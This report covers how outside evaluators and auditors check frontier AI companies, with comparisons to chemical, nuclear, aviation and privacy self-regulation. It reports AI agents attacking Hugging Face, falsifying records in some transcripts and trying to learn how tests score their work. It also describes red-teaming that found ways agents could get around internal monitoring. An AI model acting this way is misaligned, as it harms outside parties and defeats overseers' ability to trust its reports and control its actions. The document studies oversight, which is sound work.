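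An internal audit function is a group of employees who check whether the company follows its own rules. They report to the board or one of its committees, not to the executives whose work they check. At an AI company, they could confirm that the safety team ran every test the framework promises and that executives saw the results before a release. An internal auditor at OpenAI could have taken the two employees' emails about monitoring to the board. But internal auditors may not have the training to judge whether a biology test was sound, and they normally cannot take a problem outside the company. Most of the AI companies that Stelling and colleagues graded had not promised to have an internal audit function.

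In an independent audit, a party with no stake in the company checks whether the company follows its stated rules. The auditor can compare those rules with the company's records, but usually sees only what the contract or the law covers.

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work in a company's offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. They can test its safeguards themselves and look into anything that seems odd, whether or not the company has a rule about it.

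| | Internal audit | Independent audit | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | Usually the company | Varies, and some evaluators take no fee |
| Access | Whatever the board allows | Records and staff that the contract or law covers | Live systems, staff and documents within an agreed scope |
| Whom it can alert | The board | The board, and sometimes a regulator or the public | Executives, sometimes a board committee, and the public through a report the company may redact |
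| What it needs from staff | Complete records | Records and explanations | Help with unfamiliar systems, and frank answers |

### Three weeks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluation organization that wants embedded access, but it is right about the timing, since OpenAI had not released the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face.

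METR ran the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. It sent one staff member, David Rein, to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors and restricts the AI agents Anthropic uses in its own work. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer his questions throughout.

Rein found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. METR (2026) reported that one of them would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also reported that Anthropic had since patched some of the vulnerabilities, and that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's public report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

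One person working for three weeks could cover only part of the monitoring. The published account does not mention any check of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, such as whether the alarm reaches a person in time. This gap is significant because even a good monitor does little if nobody acts on its alarms. METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a follow-up.

### Six days and three weeks at OpenAI

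In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated why OpenAI's agents had behaved as they did in the Hugging Face attack. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice because of limitations in the data, and they spent six days there in total.

They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agent activity and 1.2 million message-board entries. This was far too much for a few people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. Among other things, they found that the models were strongly motivated to learn how the test would score their work.

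The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure, so they could check the transcripts only against what OpenAI chose to give them. They estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and that the agents had falsified records in about 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a separate, deeper exercise, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent July 21 to August 11 testing the system that watches OpenAI's internal agents. The pair wanted to know how much agent activity OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could in principle disable or get around the monitoring. They could read the company's code, the monitors' instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen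 researchers and engineers.

They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI's staff a 61-page report. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The exercise covered the system only as it stood by July 21, and OpenAI was already changing it, so when METR published its account on October 22, outsiders could not tell how well the current system worked.

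Such a check is useful because a company's coverage figure can be accurate for the activity it counts and still leave out the activity that matters most. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 percent of its internal traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### The case for embedded assessments

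*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses these early exercises to argue that developers should start hosting evaluators permanently. It presents deeper access under tighter security as the main benefit. An evaluator in the office can use a company laptop in a supervised room instead of working remotely with login details that someone could steal.

Their other arguments concern what evaluators can learn on site. Some risks depend on which tools and permissions a company gives its agents, and a copy of that environment built for outsiders may be inaccurate or soon out of date. Evaluators on site can ask the engineers who run a safeguard how it works and compare their answers with the documents. They may find a weakness before it causes an incident. If one happens anyway, they already know the systems and have a contract in place, so they can start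 investigating sooner.

Companies have reasons to hesitate before letting outside evaluators in. An evaluator may overhear a trade secret and later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before evaluators can take such a job, and point out that this could make evaluators less of a risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor at once. Courts may also order a company to hand over what reviewers wrote. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach.

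Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a company and its evaluators have to settle.

| Question | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents, or whether models pursue the goals their developers intend | All three, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff or documents | From all of them, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
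| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the company chooses, on a schedule, after certain events or unannounced | If they cannot stay continuously, on a schedule and after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Terms on all four, agreed in advance |
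| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Whom do they alert? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board or a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body if neither resolves a serious concern |

The timing of a visit affects what evaluators find. A company that decides each time whether to invite them may wait until it expects a good result. A fixed schedule removes that choice but gives staff time to prepare. Unannounced visits avoid both problems, but the company may need time to vet the visitors and set up secure equipment. Evaluators based permanently at the company don't need to schedule visits, but they may grow too close to its staff. Charnock et al. suggest that these evaluators' colleagues based elsewhere regularly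 review their findings.

The early exercises support the claim that embedded evaluators find weaknesses. There is less evidence that they prevent incidents, because no one knows whether any of the flaws they reported would have caused an incident. The evaluators arrived at OpenAI only after the Hugging Face attack, so they could not have prevented it.

### How much an audit can establish

A company can call almost any review an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence a review justifies.

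- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
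- AAL-3 would take still fewer of the company's claims for granted. Nobody can yet carry it out.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. It is not yet feasible either.

By this standard, deep access does not guarantee high assurance. Rein could see a lot of Anthropic's monitoring, but an AAL-2 audit would also have to examine areas like information security and how executives make safety decisions. An auditor who examined all of those but relied on the safety team's summaries would also fall short.

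Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when its main assumptions no longer hold. This rule would suit the review of OpenAI's monitoring, since the system was changing while the evaluators were testing it. Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted it. But they also call for an official body that could take accreditation away from careless auditors.

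### The audit duty in Illinois and two California measures

From 2028, SB 315 in Illinois will require each large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks. So the auditor, whom the company can replace, will mainly compare what the company wrote with what it did.

Audits under SB 315 should help where a company has made specific promises, because an auditor should notice a skipped test and the safety team can warn executives of this before they cancel one. Audits will help much less where the company's framework is vague. SB 315 also does not give the auditor a right to anything like an employee's access. An auditor checking OpenAI's compliance might never have looked at the monitoring gap that Rein and Kaufman were free to search for.

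California's SB 813 and AB 1405 address who does the auditing, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 provides for private, state-recognized organizations that verify the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors and a way to report auditor misconduct.

A register can keep out unqualified or dishonest auditors, but it doesn't give people a reason to enter the field. Illinois creates demand for auditors but doesn't supply them. The two approaches could work well together, because qualified people are scarce. Rein, for example, carried out the exercise at Anthropic and was one of the two contributors to the account of OpenAI's monitoring. If all the large developers need an audit in the same year, some may get one from a firm that has never examined a frontier model.

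### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since September

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on September 12.

Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on September 18. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access.

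Anthropic provides the six-person METR team with equipment and office space. It says the team has roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and it encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with that team. METR will publish its conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

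METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment and one on the automation of AI research. It had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before it had a team inside the company, so these reviews alone do not show what the new access has added.

OpenAI took longer and has offered less. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors on September 22, one of which would give the company time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

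Each group has a limited task. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

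Transluce's pilot with OpenAI falls short of what Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about any such model. A finding about models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face would therefore reach the board's Safety and Security Committee, which receives the unredacted report, but not the public.

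The rules on talking to employees may matter even more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

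Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says that executives dismissed a warning about monitoring, Apollo can probably test the monitoring, but it has no obvious way to prove that the executives dismissed the warning. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

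OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. A cautious start is defensible while there are no agreed standards, but Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier, also without such standards.

### Independence and access that a company can withdraw

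Under Anthropic's stated criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR largely meets the financial criterion. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Anthropic pays METR no fee and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing.

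Accenture's position is less clear. The firm helps businesses adopt AI, so it may not want to embarrass a leading supplier. But if Anthropic is paying Accenture, the firm can afford to lose one client more easily than a small nonprofit could.

Evaluators can also have social ties to the companies they evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not, partly because it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. That may be true, but the people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them mostly know one another. A strict ban on social ties would exclude many of them, so rules on disclosure and outside review of the findings seem more practical for now.

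There is also some evidence that METR will publish findings that cause trouble for its host. NPR reports that METR's review of how far AI has sped up Anthropic's research prompted calls for new regulation. However, Anthropic may not have minded the review or wanted to suppress it.

Gyges's other objection is harder to answer. Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them. METR's main protection is that Anthropic would look bad if it ended the arrangement. This was a strong incentive in October, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and discussed its safety measures at length in its presentation to investors. It could be weaker in three years, when a critical report might delay an important model.

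An evaluator who relies on a company for access may soften a criticism to keep that access, even if the company never threatens to withdraw it. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. This is only a partial remedy, because publishing a refusal does not reverse it.

A legal right of access would solve much of this problem. It would also remove a disadvantage that Charnock and colleagues identify in voluntary schemes, where a company that lets evaluators in risks bad publicity and lawsuits it could avoid by keeping them out. Anthropic has promised employee-like access, but no law requires it, and the audits that Illinois will require do not include it.

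### Whether outsiders can replace the internal team

The 2026 exercises suggest that outside evaluators need internal teams. At OpenAI, a dozen employees explained the monitoring to two visitors. At Anthropic, staff answered questions and gave feedback for three weeks. Employees had also built the monitoring that the visitors tested, and had to repair it. Six METR staff could not take over the daily work of testing each new model, reading alerts and responding to incidents. Even if they could, nobody independent would be checking their work.

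Internal teams also seem to need outsiders. Outside evaluators at both companies found vulnerabilities that staff had missed. An outside report may also help a team persuade executives to pay for a fix.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's safeguards have 20 weaknesses. A safety team alone gets 8 fixed. Outside evaluators at a company with no safety staff get only 1 fixed, because few people there can explain the systems or act on the report. If the two together get 13 fixed, the interaction is 13 − 8 − 1 = +4, and they are complements. If the evaluators mostly found weaknesses the team was already fixing, the total might stay at 8, and the interaction would be −1, making them substitutes. Outside evaluators have found new vulnerabilities, which makes complements more likely, but nobody has tested what they achieve at a frontier developer without a safety team.

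Executives at a company that hosts six respected evaluators could still treat them as a substitute for its own safety team, and cut the team or ignore its advice. Anthropic has said that evaluators "do not reduce our accountability", but no rule stops a company from acting as if they did.

Evaluators also need employees to feel free to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact there. Whatever the reason, the next employee in that job may check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question. SB 53's special whistleblower protection does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators.

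## In-house safety and compliance staff in other industries

Chemical plants, nuclear operators and aircraft makers employed safety staff long before AI companies existed. Some worked under strict regulators and others under almost no outside pressure. Their record, which includes ten years of pollution data and the investigation of two fatal crashes, can show what happened after companies promised to regulate themselves.

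### A chemical industry program without sanctions

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share who viewed it favorably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental program that every member had to adopt.

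The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the codes required companies to carry out certain functions and employ certain specialists, but let each company choose its own targets. A company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. SB 53 gives AI developers similar freedom over their frameworks, but it also requires them to publish those frameworks and allows fines for violating them.

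Responsible Care had no such penalty. Members graded their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules also limit how far competitors can punish one another.

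King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They used government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 at 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, and gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals. They estimated each plant's expected releases from its size and what it made. A plant that released 130 units when 100 were expected counted as dirtier than its peers, and as improving if that gap shrank the following year.

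Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to belong to the program, and members improved no faster than non-members. Members improved more slowly in two of the four main statistical models. The difference was not significant in the other two, which compared each company or plant with itself over time. Those two models are a weak test because they rely only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

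The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade. Non-members made faster cuts after the program began, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest the program may have helped non-members more, by drawing critics' attention to them. Lenox also credited public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

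The lack of sanctions could explain the result in two ways. A dirty company could join to improve its reputation without risking expulsion. After joining, it could adopt the codes on paper and save the cost of following them. Because every member had the same logo, outsiders could not easily tell which companies were trying to follow the codes.

This study measured membership, not the size or quality of each company's safety staff, and non-members may have employed good environmental engineers too. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox did not measure worker injuries or accidents, where the program could have done more good. Their result is evidence that promising to have staff and procedures is not enough, but it does not show that the staff are useless.

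By 2002, Responsible Care had replaced its old codes and added a security program with mandatory outside verification. King and Lenox's research played a direct role in improving Responsible Care, according to a federal report cited in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that year. INPO sends teams to review each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, so a plant's safety managers have to explain their work to people who do the same job elsewhere.

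Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over 100 interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a dramatic improvement afterward, with INPO as a powerful force behind it. The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) puts pressure on the executives who control safety budgets. In a closed session at a yearly conference, chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. A safety manager who has been asking for money has a much stronger case after the chief executive sees the plant near the bottom of that list.

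INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to share its assessment of a plant with the commission. The commission could then inspect for itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer also takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums, so an operator could pay higher premiums after a bad review even if the regulator never saw it.

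King and Lenox lean toward the view that sanctions made the difference between Responsible Care and INPO, but they point out that the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition. A utility with a regional monopoly does not lose its customers to a rival when it closes a reactor for repairs.

Rees also had no comparison group, because every US nuclear operator belongs to INPO. The commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience with a fairly young technology, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without INPO.

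### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft is safe, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees are known as authorized representatives. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they do this work. This gives them a formal duty to the regulator that safety staff at AI companies do not have.

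The arrangement failed on the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and the crashes killed all 346 people on board.

Democratic staff of a congressional committee spent 18 months investigating, with about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Their report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that some of the representatives had known about problems with MCAS years before the crashes:

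- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan.
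- In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing delivered the plane with that weakness.
- In 2016, a representative raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address them, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.

The committee says that some of the representatives' failures to inform the FAA did not break the agency's rules. Under Braithwaite's scheme, by contrast, the head of Boeing's compliance staff would have committed a crime by failing to report that management had overruled them.

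A 2016 Boeing survey suggests why the representatives kept quiet. Of the respondents, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing was trying to catch up with a new Airbus plane, and managers of the 737 MAX program kept a countdown clock, which one of them called an "excitement generator", in their conference room.

The representatives also had reason to doubt that the FAA would back them. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, including over the 787's lightning protection. In a draft survey of FAA safety employees, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49 percent believed safety concerns would not be addressed. The committee called this regulatory capture.

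Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee who does delegated work at a large aircraft manufacturer, and a supervisor who interferes with that work can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that, like MCAS, can control the plane without a pilot's command.

The act set up an expert panel, which reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganization of its representatives had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. It is hard to make people fully independent of the company that employs them, even with a law written for that purpose.

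The committee started from a disaster and looked for its causes, so its report shows how delegation can fail but not how often. US flying became much safer over the two decades before the crashes, while the FAA was delegating work to manufacturers. There is also no comparable survey from a project that went well, and if 39 percent of representatives felt undue pressure on every new aircraft, pressure alone would not explain why this one crashed.

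### Privacy officers and uncertain law

Boeing's representatives had detailed technical rules to apply, but chief privacy officers, who oversee how a company handles personal data, often have to work out what the law requires. In the United States, much of their work has involved guessing what the Federal Trade Commission would regard as unfair or deceptive.

For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as leaders. They found that the Federal Trade Commission, privacy advocates and the press had pushed companies to go beyond notices and consent forms and avoid using data in ways that would violate customers' expectations. Legal uncertainty can give a privacy officer influence, because executives who fear an unpredictable regulator need someone senior to tell them what might cause trouble, whereas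 a junior employee could complete a checklist.

Bamberger and Mulligan then extended the research to five countries, with almost one hundred interviews with privacy officers, regulators and other professionals. In *The Modern Privacy Function*, they report that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, despite the two countries' very different laws. According to the publisher's summary of their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2024, first published in 2015), these two countries had more ambiguous regulation and the strongest corporate privacy management. Companies in more rule-bound countries, such as France and Spain, tended toward compliance procedures.

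SB 53's vagueness isn't necessarily a weakness, because it might make an AI company's safety lead more important if executives worry about how the state will interpret the law. The Federal Trade Commission gave privacy officers similar leverage by bringing cases. California's attorney general has taken no public enforcement action under SB 53, so executives have less reason to worry.

Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, is much more pessimistic about ambiguity. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance products, and studied product demonstrations and industry literature. Waldman argues that unclear laws let companies define their own duties, often as avoiding lawsuits and investigations. Training sessions, audits and paper trails are then treated as privacy protection, as Edelman's theory predicts.

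Waldman thinks clearer rules do not necessarily help. If the rules mostly require procedures, a company can buy software that produces the paperwork. Waldman accepts that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers but thinks they are "pushing against a powerful tide".

The two accounts may both be accurate, because the researchers spoke to different people. For their first study, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed recognized leaders, who probably had more influence than a typical privacy officer. Waldman also spoke to engineers and vendors, who see what happens to a policy after the privacy officer has written it. An AI company could likewise have a respected head of safety whose policies have little effect on how engineers run experiments.

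Neither side measured whether people's data became safer. Researchers could settle the disagreement by comparing how often companies with strong and weak privacy officers misuse data, or by counting the products those officers delayed or changed.

### When companies keep their promises

Better outcome data exists on factories that promised to find and fix their own pollution violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when such promises led to better compliance, using a sample of US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003.

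Facilities were more likely to keep their promise to self-regulate when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

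Threats make a company's promises less reliable, while close surveillance makes them more reliable. One explanation is that a company under threat may promise whatever makes the threat go away and lose interest once it is gone, whereas surveillance continues after the promise. Ruvinsky writes in *Virtue or Else*, an article about the study, that sanctions improve compliance but that regulators' watchfulness matters more for these promises. Short adds that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs".

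In another paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of these facilities. The researchers found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records, but no such evidence among those with worse records.

Surveillance makes a promise to self-police more valuable, so the two are complements, yet regulators responded to the promise by watching less, as if the two were substitutes. Watching less may be sensible for a factory with a clean record, since it frees inspectors to visit worse ones. It would be riskier for a factory with a bad record, because it could remove the pressure that makes a promise work, but Toffel and Short found no evidence that regulators watched such factories less.

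OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access while state attorneys general were looking into the Hugging Face attack. Short and Toffel's results suggest caution about promises made under such pressure, although an AI company is very different from a factory.

### Four conditions that differ between industries

In-house staff seem to have achieved more in some of these industries than in others. Four conditions help explain the difference: whether a company faces sanctions if it ignores its staff or breaks its promises, whether the regulator has the expertise to tell good safety work from bad, whether staff can report a problem without depending on the goodwill of the executives they criticize, and whether an accident at one company would hurt the others. On the last condition, Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that a whole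 industry often suffers when self-regulation fails.

| Case | Sanctions | Regulator's expertise | Staff independence | Shared exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | None in practice | No regulator checked the program | Low, companies graded themselves | High after Bhopal |
| Nuclear power and INPO | Strong, including shutdown and higher premiums | High | Outside reviewers supported plant staff | Very high |
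| Boeing before 2020 | Strong on paper | High among engineers, but managers overruled them | Low, despite a formal duty to the FAA | Fairly low, since the grounding did not affect Airbus |
| US privacy officers | Moderate, and hard to predict | Mostly legal | Varied by company | Moderate, since scandals can lead to new laws |
| Clean Air Act self-policing | Moderate | High where inspectors visited often | Company employees | Low |

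Shared exposure was not enough by itself to improve safety. After Bhopal, chemical companies were highly exposed through their shared reputation, but King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing how people see the industry, without changing what it does. Nuclear operators had the same temptation, but INPO's reviewers and the commission's inspectors could tell whether a plant had improved.

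The Boeing case shows that a regulator with sanctions and expertise can also fail if it doesn't use them. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, and it employed engineers who understood systems like those on the plane. But it lacked information that Boeing's representatives had, and its managers did not always listen to the engineers' objections.

### Which conditions frontier AI shares

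Frontier AI companies are highly exposed to one another's safety failures. The attack on Hugging Face involved one company's models, but Newsom responded by proposing rules that would bind every AI company. If OpenAI caused a worse incident, Anthropic and Google could also face much stricter laws. As with nuclear operators, there are also few enough frontier developers that an AI version of INPO could review all of them and show their chief executives how they ranked.

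AI companies face more competition than nuclear operators did. A nuclear operator gained little when a rival shut down, but an AI company that pauses a release may lose customers to one that does not. AI companies therefore have reason to help one another avoid accidents, as nuclear operators did, but also to hurry, as Boeing did. An industry body that delayed its members' products might also run into the antitrust limits that Responsible Care faced.

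Sanctions for AI developers are weaker than those in nuclear power. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer but cannot stop it from releasing a model. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale, so Europe comes closer to the kind of threat that nuclear regulators hold over plant operators. Those powers took effect only in August 2026, so it is too early to know how much AI companies fear them.

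AI regulators also have far less expertise than those in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has thousands of staff, while the Code's drafters hoped for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. If California and the EU relied on company staff to make up the difference, they would risk repeating the FAA's mistake, because an agency that delegates its technical judgment for long enough may lose the ability to check the companies' work.

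Staff independence is low at most AI companies, and in one respect lower than at Boeing, because SB 53 gives covered employees a right to report a danger to the state but no duty to. A duty can protect an employee who wants to speak, since it is easier to tell a manager that the report was required than that it was a choice. But the 737 MAX case suggests that a law creating such a duty needs to specify what staff must report and penalize managers who interfere.

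METR's team at Anthropic resembles INPO's visiting reviewers because its members know the technology and do not work for the company under review. INPO could take a bad assessment to a regulator with the power to close a plant. METR can publish its conclusions, but no US regulator could act on them in the same way.

### Selection and confounding

These comparisons are rough, partly because researchers and investigators chose the cases for their outcomes. Rees studied a celebrated recovery, and Congress investigated a disaster. Twenty manufacturers might all pressure the employees who certify their products, and only one might have a product fail badly. Investigators of that failure would find the pressure and might blame it, even though the other 19 manufacturers did the same without an accident.

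Companies also choose whether to join programs. King and Lenox found that dirtier companies joined Responsible Care, so a simple comparison of pollution levels would have made the program look harmful even if it had no effect. They reduced this problem by comparing rates of improvement and accounting for how dirty each company was at the start. They could not account for every difference between companies, such as how worried executives were about lawsuits.

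The size of a safety department is even harder to interpret. A company with 50 safety staff and five accidents may look worse than one with five staff and two accidents, but its accident rate is much lower if it runs ten times as many plants. It probably also hired more safety staff because its work was more dangerous, and that danger would hide some of the good they did.

None of these studies compares similar companies with and without in-house safety staff under both strong and weak regulation, so none can measure how a team and a mandate interact. Short and Toffel come closest, because regulators watched some self-policing facilities more than others. But inspectors do not choose facilities at random. The study may understate the effect of surveillance if they mostly visited troublesome facilities, or overstate it if they mostly visited big ones with large compliance departments.

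AI also lacks a good measure of results. King and Lenox could compare companies because the government made every large plant report the same list of chemicals each year. AI catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons, but near misses may be common enough. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control would be far more useful if every developer had to count such events by the same definition and report how much testing it had done.

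## Experiments on voluntary action and support for regulation

Toffel and Short found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of factories that had promised to police themselves. The model of heading off legislation predicts a similar effect on voters and legislators, who might support a law less once they hear that companies are already acting. Researchers have tested this by randomly varying what people are told about companies' voluntary action before asking for their views on a law.

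### Voters, activists and officials

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments that tested whether voluntary programs, in which companies restrain their own behavior, reduce demand for strict government rules. The participants were voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can demand environmental rules. The conservation group Audubon helped with the study of activists.

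Fairly modest voluntary programs reduced support for regulation among voters, activists and officials. Voters matter because legislators want to be reelected. Activists matter because they do much of the work of organizing a campaign, and their response is more surprising because one might expect them to see through a modest offer. Officials can stop a rule themselves, so a company that persuades them may not need to persuade anyone else.

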